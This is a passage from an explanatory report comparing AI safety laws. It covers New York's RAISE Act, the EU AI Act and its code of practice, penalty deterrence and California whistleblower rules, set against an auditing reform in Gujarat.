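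The original bill would have let the state's attorney general read a company's full safety plan, while the public saw a redacted version. The final version instead sends companies' reports to a new office within the state's financial regulator, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. From 2028 the office will publish a yearly report about safety incidents, but IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the office will combine and anonymise the information. Readers may therefore learn about an incident but not which company was responsible.

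The new office could still make New York's law stronger than California's in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the financial regulator has broad power to write and enforce rules, so it might be able to ask for better evidence without waiting for a new law. The main threat to the Act may come from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in favour of lighter national rules for AI, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* warned that this could lead to a federal challenge. However, only Congress or a court can override a state law, not an executive order.

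### The European Union

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signatories must consider four dangers in particular: biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. Each company chooses its own thresholds but has to justify them. It gives its full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The code also calls for independent outside testers in many cases. xAI signed the safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign any part of the code.

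The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, and it lets the Commission demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce the danger or take the model off the European market. California's law gives the state no comparable power to test a model. Europe can therefore, in principle, repeat the measurements, as the engineers did in Gujarat, but only if the Commission has enough skilled people and chooses to use them.

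### Penalties and whistleblowers

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could save $50 million by skipping a month of safety tests that the law required. A single $1 million penalty would not deter the company, even if it was certain to be caught. In Europe the fine could reach $600 million, so the company would expect to lose money by skipping the tests if it thought the chance of such a fine was more than 1 in 12. Damage to its reputation might matter more than the fine in either place.

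California also protects whistleblowers, who could tell the state things that a company's summaries leave out. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that they can sue if the company retaliates. The protection took effect after the date Kim says xAI fired him. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, but lawmakers removed contractors before the bill passed. If a company makes safety part of everyone's job, this definition could cover all of its employees or very few.

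### How the laws compare with the Gujarat reform

All three laws ordinarily let the company choose its assessor. Its own staff can do most of the work, and it usually selects and pays any outside assessors. None of the laws rewards assessors for accuracy. Europe comes closest to the Gujarat reform because its regulators can test a model themselves, but the Act does not require them to check a fixed share of companies' results. The auditors in Gujarat knew that engineers would repeat one reading in five, whereas an AI company can only guess how likely a check is.
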